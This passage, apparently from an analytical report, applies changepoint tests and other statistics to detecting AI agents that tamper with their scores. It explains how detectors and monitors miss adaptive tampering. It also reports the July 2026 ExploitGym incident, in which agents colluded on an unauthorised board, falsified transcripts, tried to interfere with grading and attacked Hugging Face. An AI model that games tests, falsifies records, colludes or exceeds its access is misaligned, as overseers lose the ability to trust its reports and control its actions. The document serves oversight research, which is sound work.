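Early edits are especially hard for changepoint tests to detect because they leave few clean scores for comparison. If tampering begins after the fifth of 100 iterations and raises the score by one standard deviation of the noise, the expected z is about 2.2. A search across all iterations would usually miss the jump, while a test at the point of the edit would detect it slightly more than half the time. But Luna flagged most of the iterations in both HyperAgents and DGM, so its findings would seldom supply a single point to test, and reading the edits is more useful there than testing the scores.

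### When part of the record is missing

Detection gets worse when an auditor sees only an agent's actions and not its written reasoning. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,632 records in which three models passed a task's tests without solving it as intended, after being told to look for ways to do so. GPT-5.4 rated how suspicious each record looked, and the team compared these ratings with those for 2,352 honest records.

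| What the judge could see in the hacking records | Chance of rating a hack above an honest record | Hacks caught at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and actions | 97% | 82% |
| Actions, with reasoning rewritten to hide the hack | 95% | 62% |
| Actions and their results only | 92% | 44% |

The loss looks small on the first measure, but the second matters more to a developer who can investigate only a limited number of alarms. Without the reasoning, the judge missed more than half of the hacks.

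Part of that drop may come from the design of the comparison. Bercovich and colleagues removed the commentary from the hacking records but reused the same ratings of the honest records, so the judge may have reacted to the lack of commentary as well as to the missing evidence. Many of the hacks left the tests intact, so the figures describe cheating in general, not only tampering with tests.

Developers should still be cautious about relying on the reasoning, because the agent writes it. Tool calls and their results are harder for the agent to falsify if the harness records them independently.

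### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

A log is trustworthy only if the agent can't change what goes into it or edit it afterwards. In Xi'an, somebody erased the security videos before the inspector arrived. An agent with write access to its own transcript could erase it or make up a more innocent one, as happened in the 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents. Self-improving agents may also alter the code that creates the records. In DGM, 30% of Luna's findings concerned recording, including changes to logging.

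The program that writes the log should run outside the agent's environment, under an account the agent can't use. It should send each entry immediately to storage where the agent can't delete or overwrite anything. If the log stays in the agent's folder until the task ends, a backup made then may preserve only a falsified version. The original scoring files and their hashes need the same protection, because an agent that replaces both a file and its stored hash will pass the check.

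Atinafu's harness only partly met these conditions. It recorded the edits itself, but the file-access log ran in the same process as the agent's code, so that code could in principle have turned the logging off.

The lack of a log entry is evidence that nothing changed only if the log is complete enough. If a European weather station's history has no entry for 1985, that is little evidence that the station stayed the same that year, because the observers may not have recorded a change. If an agent's log covers every write to the scoring files, and the entry numbers show that none have been lost or removed, the lack of a recorded edit is good evidence that the agent didn't make one.

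When the log contains a suspicious edit, developers can often measure its effect by undoing that edit alone and rescoring the same work. If the score falls from 56% to 44%, the edit had added 12 percentage points. Climatologists can do something similar only when observers kept the old and new instruments running side by side, as they did at Valentia. For most old station moves, nobody made this comparison, and it is too late to make it now.

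## What if the agent adapts its tampering to the test?

Changepoint tests work best when tampering begins at a definite moment, adds a lot to the score and then continues. Training can favour whatever kind of tampering a detector misses, so developers need to know what each test can't detect and which other checks could detect it.

### When there is no clean period, no lasting step or no single cause

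A test for a change assumes that the record starts with a clean period. If an agent tampers from the first checkpoint, its inflated score looks like its normal level. A short clean period helps little, because it gives only a rough estimate of the normal level. With noise of 8 percentage points, the average of five clean checkpoints has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and later data can't make it more precise. By the detectability rule, the test can't reach z = 3, however long the record after the change, unless the clean period has at least 9 (σ/δ)² values. That is nine checkpoints for a shift as large as the noise and 144 for a shift a quarter as large. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, prove a general version of this limit. If a change comes too early for its size, no test that runs as the data arrive can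 detect it reliably, however much data follows.

The tests also assume that a change lasts, so they can miss an agent that tampers only now and then, just as they can miss officials who interfere with a pollution monitor for a few hours.

Explaining a break by its date assumes that only one thing changed then. Suppose developers give an agent a better search tool after checkpoint 20, and the agent starts editing the tests at about the same time. The score rises from 44% to 56%, and the new tool seems to explain the rise. Climatologists have the same problem when a weather station moves and gets a new thermometer at about the same time. If two breaks at a station are less than 24 months apart, the pairwise algorithm of Menne and Williams estimates only their combined effect. Breaks in opposite directions can also hide each other. In one simulated record, the algorithm missed a drop of 0.45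 standard deviations and a rise of 0.70 ten months later.

The developers can separate the two causes by rescoring the agent's finished work with a clean copy of the tests. If the clean score is 52%, tampering added 4 points and the other 8 are real. This comparison also works when there is no clean period.

### Slow changes

If an agent tampered in a slowly growing share of its attempts, its score could drift gradually, just as a weather station's readings may warm a little each year as a town grows around it. Tests for sudden steps can miss such a drift or mistake it for an ordinary trend.

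If the distortion rises steadily from zero to δ over the whole record, the average of the second half exceeds that of the first by only δ/2. A step test then needs four times as many values as it would if the distortion jumped by δ in the middle, and a slope test needs three times as many. For example, if δ equals the standard deviation of the noise, reaching z = 3 takes 36 values for a sudden jump with a step test, 144 for a steady rise with a step test, and 108 for a steady rise with a slope test.

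A test that allows for slopes and steps together has less power to find steps. A straight line can explain three-quarters of the variation that a step in the middle of a record produces, which leaves only a quarter as evidence of the step. The test would need 144 values instead of 36 to detect the same step. Menne and Williams therefore search for plain steps first and then check whether a slope fits better.

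That approach has its own drawbacks. Menne and Williams simulated networks in which about 60% of the stations had a gradual drift as well as steps. The algorithm still found about 67% of the steps, but the share of reported breaks that were false rose from 7% to 20%. It often reported the beginning or end of a drift as a step, and it could barely distinguish drifts of two years or less from steps. It could also miss very slow drifts completely. When a station drifted by half a standard deviation over 100 values, the algorithm classified 51% of its difference series as flat. Drifts are also harder to attribute, because one station's drift may appear to start and stop at different times in comparisons with different neighbours.

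Climatologists can accept these errors because correcting for plain steps removes most of a drift's effect on the long-term trend. In the simulations with drifts, this correction reduced the typical trend error from 2.9 to 0.5 standard deviations per century. A step somewhere along the drift is much less useful to a developer who wants to know when tampering began.

If the developer can recompute the score exactly, a 5-point gap between the reported and recomputed scores is as easy to find when it develops over 300 training steps as when it appears overnight. If the reference score is noisy, the developer should compare new scores with those from a fixed, trusted period, because a baseline based on recent scores will rise with them and hide a slow increase.

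### How much distortion builds up before an alarm

Under the detectability rule, halving the shift quadruples the number of evaluations needed to detect it. Each score is then distorted by half as much, but for four times as long, so the total distortion before detection doubles:

total distortion = δ × number of evaluations, which is proportional to δ × σ²/δ² = σ²/δ

A better test can't remove this relationship. Tang and colleagues prove that for moderate shifts, and a small probability α of ever raising a false alarm, the average delay in the worst case is at least

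σ² / (4δ²) × ln(1/α)

The logarithm means that strictness costs relatively little. Lowering α from 0.1% to 0.01% raises this minimum delay by only a third.

The table applies the rule to CUSUM, the running total described earlier, with noise of 8 points and an allowance of 0.5. Delays are average numbers of checkpoints, and total distortion is the sum of the points added at each checkpoint until the alarm.

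| Points added by tampering | Delay, threshold 5 | Total distortion, threshold 5 | Delay, threshold 4 | Total distortion, threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 70 | 5 | 55 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 8 | 65 |
| 4 | 38 | 150 | 27 | 105 |
| 2 | 140 | 280 | 77 | 155 |

At a threshold of 5, tampering that adds 2 points does about four times as much total damage as tampering that adds 12. Lowering the threshold to 4 nearly halves the damage from the smallest shift, but increases false alarms from about one every 940 checkpoints to about one every 340.

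The developers could instead tune the test to small shifts. With an allowance of 0.125 and a threshold of about 13, the test still gives one false alarm in 940 checkpoints and detects the 2-point shift after about 80, but it takes about 10 checkpoints instead of 6 to detect the 12-point shift. Reducing the noise speeds up detection of both small and large shifts. With four times as many independent tasks at each checkpoint, the noise falls to 4 points, and the original test detects a 4-point shift after about 10 checkpoints instead of 38.

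The right setting for the test depends on how developers use the scores. During training, each inflated reward pushes the model further towards tampering, so small shifts add up and it is worth using a test sensitive enough to detect them. When someone compares finished models, a 2-point distortion causes a 2-point error regardless of how long it has lasted.

### How a detector selects what it misses

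Suppose a detector catches 90% of one kind of tampering and 20% of another. At first, 80% of an agent's tampering is of the first kind, so the detector catches 76% overall. The developers give no reward for the attempts it flags. Of every 100 tampered attempts, 8 of the first kind and 16 of the second are still rewarded, so two-thirds of the rewarded tampering is the kind the detector usually misses.

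If the agent's next attempts at tampering follow the same proportions, the detector will catch only 43% of them, and after another round only 24%. The rate falls because training has removed most of the tampering the detector was good at finding. The detector will also raise fewer alarms, which the developers could mistake for success.

*hacktrace* (2026) describes this feedback loop. Shihab and colleagues' countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 55% in controlled tests, but the researchers expect them to do worse in practice, partly because agents will adapt to detectors.

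### Experiments on training against detectors

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on programming problems where the agent could overwrite the tests. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, ten times in each setup. The detectors included a larger language model that judged the submitted code and a probe that read the agent's internal activity. When they simply penalised flagged attempts, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

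The same study also tested artificial detectors, made by taking the true answers and reversing some of them at random. Artificial detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as, or better than, real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern that an agent can learn to exploit. With the 90% detector, tampering earned an average reward of about 0.8, while trying to solve the problem earned about 1.25. A real detector may make fewer mistakes at first, but if it repeatedly misses the same kind of tampering, that kind comes to earn more reward than honest work.

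All the judges scored about the same before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it. Light penalties failed to stop the hacking. Heavier ones suppressed more of it, but with the heaviest graded penalty, 40% of runs ended with a model that produced almost no correct solutions.

Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which drops flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them. Screening with the probe stopped the agent's internal activity from shifting in ways that lowered the probe's score, but the agent could still exploit the mistakes the probe had made from the start. Screening did not help with the language-model judge.

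Easier problems reduced hacking even without a detector. On the easiest set, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with all of them on the hardest set, presumably because honest attempts earned a reward more often on easier problems.

After an agent has been trained against a detector, that detector's readings are poor evidence that the training stopped the tampering. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on programming tasks where it could cheat by writing code that merely reproduced the visible test's answer. In six runs, they penalised the model according to how early in its reasoning it settled on its final answer, because settling early was often a sign of this cheating. The median penalty score fell to zero in all six runs, but hidden tests showed that the model cheated in 9–16% of attempts in three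 runs and 88–94% in the other three.

Three further runs used a probe that had passed its checks before training. During training, the software read the probe at a different point in the text, where its score was almost zero from the first recorded step. All three runs ended with cheating in more than 95% of attempts. The probe had never worked properly inside the training loop, so adaptation wasn't the main cause. The developers could have found this fault by testing the installed probe on known cases of cheating.

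### Changepoint tests built for corrupted data

Statisticians have designed changepoint tests for records that somebody may have falsified. Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, assume that each reading is false with probability ε. An adversary can choose the false values differently at each time to fake a change or hide a real one.

The method slides a window along the record and compares the level just before each date with the level just after it. It calculates each level as an average based on the narrowest range that contains most of the readings, so a few extreme values have little influence.

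One study tested its method for detecting breaks in a data series on daily PM2.5 figures for Beijing from 2017 to 2021. On the original data, the method and two others found the same two breaks. The researchers then replaced 100 of the first 1,000 values and 50 of the rest with false ones. Their method still found the two original breaks, while the others missed both and reported a false one.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

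- Fewer than half of the readings are false, and the analyst knows roughly what share. Nobody can estimate that share from the data without assuming something about the genuine or false readings.
- The jump is larger than about σ√ε, ignoring a constant factor. With 4% of readings false, that is a fifth of the noise, and collecting more data doesn't lower the limit. Tang and colleagues show that it can be lower, at nearly σε, if extreme genuine readings are rare.
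- The readings are independent. Scores from successive checkpoints usually aren't, and *Offline Change Detection under Contamination* (2022) criticises the method for this. It also warns that the way the method divides the data to calculate its averages could hide real breaks.
- The false readings are scattered. Li and Yu acknowledge that an adversary who puts them all next to a real break can shift its estimated date by as many readings as are false. In a record of 1,000 readings with 10% false, that is 100 readings.

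These tests also solve a somewhat different problem from the one developers have. They ignore scattered false readings in order to detect real changes, but an agent that tampers occasionally produces scattered false readings, which are what developers want to find. If the agent tampers at every checkpoint after some date, more than half of the later readings are false, and the guarantee no longer applies. The methods seem more useful for protecting a reference series that may contain some bad scores, or for estimating an agent's real progress. Developers could then inspect the readings that the methods left out.

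### Looking for single readings and suspicious gaps

Impulse tests, which Turiel and Kaufmann used on the Chinese data, look for individual readings that don't fit. To be flagged at the 1% level, a reading has to be at least about 2.6 standard deviations from its expected value. If the noise has a standard deviation of 8 points, such a test would catch an isolated distortion of 24 points about two-thirds of the time, but one of 8 points only about 6% of the time. The test also treats the relation that holds most of the time as normal, so if an agent inflates most of its scores, the honest ones will be the outliers.

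The threshold test looks for too many results just above a pass mark and too few just below. It works only when there is an incentive to reach that mark, so it became less useful in China once average pollution replaced the number of blue-sky days as the main target.

The threshold test is also weaker for agents because an honest agent, unlike a city trying to control its daily pollution, can often keep working until it just passes and then stop. That alone would create a gap at the pass mark. Developers should therefore test scores from first submissions and include rejected attempts, since a record of only passing results will always have a gap there.

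### Checks at random times

If developers exactly recompute the scores of a random 5% of attempts, an agent will tamper 20 times on average before they catch it. That holds whether the tampering started on the first day, grew slowly, lasted an hour or coincided with an upgrade. The total distortion before detection averages 20 times the distortion per tampered attempt, so smaller distortions do less total damage, whereas with a changepoint test they do more. This advantage disappears if the check is noisy, as when a human expert rates an essay, because detecting a small shift then takes many checks.

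Developers have to randomly select which attempts to check, and do so after the agent has finished its work. If they checked every twentieth attempt and the agent could tell which ones those were, training could teach it to behave well on them and tamper on the rest.

Random checks are more useful for detecting tampering than for penalizing it. If they catch 5% of tampered attempts and developers only withhold the reward in those cases, the other 95% still earn it. To make tampering unprofitable on average, the penalty would have to be more than 19 times what the agent gains from each success. It seems better to stop the run after a confirmed case, repair the weakness and restart from a clean checkpoint.

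### Keeping some checks out of training

Training does not directly select for evading a detector that is kept out of it, but that detector may make similar errors to the one used in training. Wong and colleagues had three other judges examine work from three of the runs trained against one judge. The agent had never trained against these other judges, yet their accuracy fell by 30–34%, compared with 43% for the judge used in training. Three runs give only rough estimates, but a second language model is clearly not a fully independent check.

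Hidden tests are less exposed to this problem because they run the agent's code and don't depend on how convincing it looks. Zhou and Tao's hidden tests distinguished runs that the detectors' scores could not. In *hacktrace*, hidden tests help label a monitor's training examples, but the monitor never receives the test results as input.

Developers can still weaken a hidden test by using it to choose between runs. Suppose 90% of training runs end in tampering, and a hidden check misses 10% of those but passes every honest run. If the developers keep retraining until a run passes, the run they accept has a 47% chance of involving tampering. A separate check, used only once and only on the accepted run, would give them a fairer estimate of whether it involved tampering.

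## What if several agents or several measurements are tampered with together?

Comparing records with their neighbours works only while the tampered records are in the minority. If most of the records shift together, the method attributes the break to the honest ones, and if all of them shift together, it finds no break. Records can shift together because the agents share information, as many did in an incident in July 2026, or because the agents are copies of one model and make the same choice without communicating.

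### When the majority is wrong

The pairwise algorithm attributes a break to the station with the most broken pairs. Two stations that shift by the same amount show no break when compared with each other, so only pairs with one shifted and one unshifted station add to the counts. The table gives the results for the four-station network described earlier.

| Stations that shift together | Count for each shifted station | Count for each unshifted station | Result |
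|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | A, correctly |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| A, B and C | 1 | 3 | D, wrongly |
| All four | 0 | – | No break found |

If k stations out of n shift together, each of them has a count of n − k and each of the others has a count of k, so the algorithm always flags the smaller group. If the groups are the same size, the result depends on which station it takes first. It would correctly flag A and B if it started with A, but wrongly flag C and D if it started with C.

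Correcting the records would then spread the error. Suppose four agents each score 44%, and after checkpoint 20 three of them learn to edit the tests and rise to 56%. The honest agent stays at 44%, so it drops 12 points relative to the others. The algorithm would lower the honest agent's earlier scores from 44% to 32% to remove the break. All four records would then show a 12-point rise, and a second run of the algorithm would find nothing wrong.

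Joint tampering can be hard to detect even if the agents' scores aren't all inflated by the same amount. If the three agents gained 11, 12 and 13 points, the differences between their scores would shift by only one or two points. With noise of 8 points, a test would need more than a thousand checkpoints to detect shifts that small.

### Why a shared shift cancels out

Add the same series c(t) to the artificial shifts s(t) of any two records, i and j, and the difference between the shifts becomes

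[s_i(t) + c(t)] − [s_j(t) + c(t)] = s_i(t) − s_j(t)

The difference between the records doesn't depend on c(t), so comparing them can't reveal it. Adding stations doesn't help. Four stations form six pairs, but only three of the differences are independent, because A − B and A − C together determine B − C. In general, n records have n unknown shifts but only n − 1 independent differences, so one series always remains undetermined.

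The pairwise algorithm fills this gap with the assumption, described by Williams and colleagues, that a lasting shift at one isolated station is a fault and not a change in the climate. In effect, the algorithm chooses the c(t) that leaves most stations unchanged. The same limit applies to several measurements of one agent's work, which is why the three measurements in the diamond vault agreed when the tampering was complete.

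### A change of thermometer across the United States

The American weather service's switch to electronic thermometers in the 1980s caused a shared shift in its readings. According to Williams and colleagues, it made daily maximum temperatures appear to fall and daily minimums appear to rise.

Because the service took several years to install the new thermometers, the pairwise algorithm could compare stations that had just changed with neighbours that hadn't. In one group of artificial networks that Williams and colleagues used, 70% of the stations shifted within seven years, by 0.35 °C on average. If the dates are evenly spread, about 28 of a station's 40 neighbours will shift during those years, but no more than 16 will do so within 24 months of the station's own shift. At least 24 neighbours are then steady around that date, so the station's jump stands out. If all 28 had shifted in the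 same month as the station, the 12 unchanged neighbours would have looked faulty. Staggering the changes didn't solve the problem completely, and any error that remained in the national trend in these tests was almost always an under-correction.

AI developers can stagger their own changes. If they install a new scoring program in half of their training runs a week before the rest, they can compare the two groups to see how the new program affects the scores.

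Parallel measurements don't require neighbours. *Effects of MMTS on Long-Term Extreme Temperature Trends* (Kunkel, Doesken and colleagues, 2017) describes two stations, at Fort Collins in Colorado and New Brunswick in New Jersey, where observers have run both kinds of thermometer side by side since the changeover. Both instruments measure the same air, so a lasting difference comes from the equipment, even if every other station in the country switched on the same day. Two sites can't represent the conditions at thousands of stations, but developers can run the old and new scoring programs on as much finished work as they like.

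The opposite errors in the maximum and minimum temperatures offer another check. The gap between the two narrowed at each station that changed, and a climatologist could look for this without data from neighbouring stations. A real change in the climate can also narrow the gap, so the check isn't conclusive. Similarly, if every agent edits the visible tests but none can reach the hidden ones, comparing each agent's visible and hidden scores may reveal tampering that a comparison between agents would miss.

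### How many honest sensors does a test need?

Engineers have studied how to detect a real change quickly when an adversary controls some of the sensors and tries to use them to hide the change or fake one. They call these sensors Byzantine, after a puzzle about an army in which some of the generals may be traitors.

A single compromised sensor is enough to make the standard method much slower at detecting a change. Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, studied CUSUM, the running total described earlier, in a network where a control centre combines the readings. When no sensor is compromised, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. With one compromised sensor, the delay grows in direct proportion to that time, so making false alarms ten times rarer makes the delay ten times as long.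 They also designed a method that restores the logarithmic growth.

*Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2019) assumes that honest sensors outnumber compromised ones, and that the largest number an attacker could compromise is known at the control centre. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai, 2016) also requires the user to set an upper limit on the number of compromised sensors. It then calculates delays and false alarms for the worst way those sensors could behave.

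A simple voting rule can tolerate compromised checks as long as a majority are intact. Suppose a developer has K separate checks on a score, and an agent can compromise at most M of them. If the developer responds only when at least M + 1 checks raise an alarm, the compromised checks can't cause a false alarm by themselves. The intact checks can raise a real one by themselves only if there are at least M + 1 of them, so K must be at least 2M + 1. Five checks can therefore tolerate two compromised ones. This rule slows the response, because if those two raise no alarm, the developer has to wait for all three intact checks.

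M is hard to determine for AI agents. Five copies of the same scoring program count as one check if the same trick works on all of them, and agents that share discoveries can quickly compromise checks that no single agent could have defeated. The 2019 paper also assumes that the readings are independent and that the analyst knows their distributions before and after the change. Developers seldom know these distributions for benchmark scores.

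### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

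Most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks they couldn't complete. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified weakness. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

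The agents soon found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts, the records of what they had done, to check how they had obtained the flags, so they worked together to deceive it. Some tried to substitute easier target programs, some tried to falsify transcripts, and others looked for ways to interfere with the grading. If all this had worked, they would have altered the task, the metadata and the measuring instrument together. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it.

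The agents were wrong about the scorer. It didn't read transcripts, so they could have passed just by submitting the flags. OpenAI reports that their extra effort did not improve their scores. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents took control of parts of the evaluation environment on 19 July while other agents were connecting to them.

Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts. In at least 96 (about 7%), some recorded actions didn't match what the agent had done.

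### What the investigators may have missed

All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler or more extensive ones and found none, but warn that they may have missed some, since these would be harder to detect. Many agents also sought to remove earlier entries from their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent succeed, but couldn't rule it out.

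The 7% is probably a minimum for the agents in the sample, since most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its environment had restarted. It isn't a rate for AI agents in general, because most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These analysis agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

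OpenAI's technical report differs on one point, saying that none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the graders and monitors use different logs or the two reports describe different attempts.

### Neighbours that cooperate and logs that are false

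The incident undermines the assumption that neighbours have independent faults. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them, and a randomly chosen agent would usually have been a clean reference. But a developer would normally compare agents on the same task, and the references would have been least reliable on the hardest tasks, where the agents on the board were concentrated.

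Cooperation also removes the staggered timing that helped climatologists, who were studying American weather stations that changed their thermometers over a period of years. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board that took part in the Hugging Face attack rose from about 20% to over 90% in less than a day. If a method of inflating scores spread that fast, a test on daily scores would show almost all the agents on the board changing together.

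Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This could lower their scores and make an honest agent look suspiciously good by comparison. It also makes penalties for individual agents less effective, because an agent that expects to fail anyway has little to lose, and others can still use what it discovered.

The false transcript entries can make a developer confident of something untrue, whereas the gaps in weather station histories leave a climatologist uncertain about what happened. However, the agents had to prepare for the falsification, and the preparations were visible in their transcripts. A developer could trust a transcript up to where the preparations begin and treat later entries as doubtful. The agents also showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, and often discussed their plans openly there.

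Wijk and colleagues also checked one record against another. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their sample produced well over 95% of the board's activity. This method applies comparison with a neighbour to logs, and it works unless agents can alter both records consistently. Agents tried to edit or delete messages on the board, but the investigators saw none succeed.

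### Copies that make the same choice

Perfect isolation would have prevented the message board, but copies of one model can behave alike without communicating. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal model. Many had tried the same shortcut before they had any contact, which is how they noticed one another. Agents also set up two message boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the second didn't know about the first.

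This makes copies poor references for each other. As shown earlier, if five reference agents each cheat independently 17% of the time, most of them will cheat in only about 4% of comparisons. Suppose instead that the copies never cheat on four-fifths of the tasks, and each cheats 86% of the time on the rest. The average rate is still about 17%, but most of the five will cheat in about 20% of comparisons. On the tasks where the copies cheat, an honest agent would look like the faulty one almost every time.

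Training links the copies even more closely, because rewarding one attempt changes the model that makes all the later ones. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a hidden program, but gained access to the original and copied it. The reward it received reinforced the behaviour. A trick can spread this way through a whole training run without the copies exchanging any messages.

Timing can help distinguish agents that communicated from agents that made the same choice independently. Copies that reach the same idea independently tend to do so after a similar amount of work, whereas agents that hear about it from each other tend to adopt it around the same time, however long each has been running. The rush to join the attack on 11 July fits the second pattern, since it included agents that OpenAI had launched on different days. But an outside event can also produce this pattern. Many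 agents stopped at once early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably shut them down.

A more direct test is to run some copies in separate environments with no shared services. If these copies tamper as often as the others, communication isn't the main cause, and better isolation won't stop the tampering. The developer should then use a different model as the reference, although that doesn't guarantee independence either, since GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined the message board too.

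### A reference that doesn't depend on the agents

Developers can detect a shared shift by comparing the scores with something none of the agents can influence. Satellite data served this purpose in China, where so many cities had underreported pollution that comparing them with each other would have hidden much of the underreporting. For agents, the equivalent is usually a recomputed score, but it has to cover everything the measurement was supposed to establish. In ExploitGym, the agents had the correct flags, so checking the flags again would not have helped. An evaluator would have had to run each agent's attack on an untouched copy of the target program.

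Impossible tasks can also serve as a reference. If a thermometer in melting ice doesn't read 0 °C, we know something is wrong without checking a second thermometer. Similarly, the true success rate on an impossible task is zero, so any pass is a sign of a fault. If a benchmark includes 50 such tasks and agents fake a pass on each with 5% probability, there is a 92% chance of at least one false pass.

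The ExploitGym figures may already contain such a sign. If 30–40% of the 898 tasks are impossible, at least 269 should remain unsolved by any model, but OpenAI counted only 198. Either the estimate is too high, or models obtained the flags for about 70 or more tasks in an unintended way. The difference also shows how hard it can be to know that a task is impossible.

Deliberately including impossible tasks is risky, since OpenAI identifies them as one of the main causes of the incident. An agent that can't succeed honestly has more reason to cheat. It would be safer to use only a few such tasks, in a well-isolated environment, and to let agents report that a task can't be done.

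### Checking that isolated agents are isolated

OpenAI's agents had used an earlier message board since May, and one internal team saw them using it late that month. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were communicating, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system after an outage in early July, which happened to erase the board. By 8 July, agents had created a new one. OpenAI says that its leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the communication.

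OpenAI now plans to use several independent layers of isolation, test them regularly with automated probes, and have its own models continuously look for weaknesses. It says its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

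Developers could also test directly for communication by giving one agent a unique, harmless phrase and searching the other agents' work for it. If the phrase turns up, information is passing between them. Its absence doesn't show that the agents are isolated, because they may be sharing other information.

### Testing the average

Subtracting one agent's score from another's removes a shared shift, but averaging the scores keeps the shift and reduces the noise. With 40 agents, independent noise of 8 points in each score falls to about 1.3 points in the average. By the detectability rule, a shared shift of 2 points would then take about 14 evaluations to detect, compared with 576 for a single agent. Noise that the agents share doesn't average out, however. If the noise in any two scores has a correlation of 0.3, which is plausible for copies of one model, the noise in the average falls only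 to 4.5 points, and detection takes about 183 evaluations.

As with a single score, a break in the average doesn't reveal its cause, so the developer still has to compare the average with an outside reference.

Suppose human experts rate a random sample of the agents' work on a scale of 0 to 100, and the gap between the automatic scores and their ratings has a standard deviation of 20 points. The developer compares the average gap for 400 pieces of work from a trusted earlier period with the average gap for 400 recent ones. The standard error of the change is about 1.4 points, so a shared inflation of 5 points would give a z of about 3.5. The comparison works even if every agent is tampering, provided the agents can't influence the experts and the experts' standards haven't changed. Because it measures only the average inflation across the group, the developer would still have to examine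 individual agents' work to find out which had tampered.
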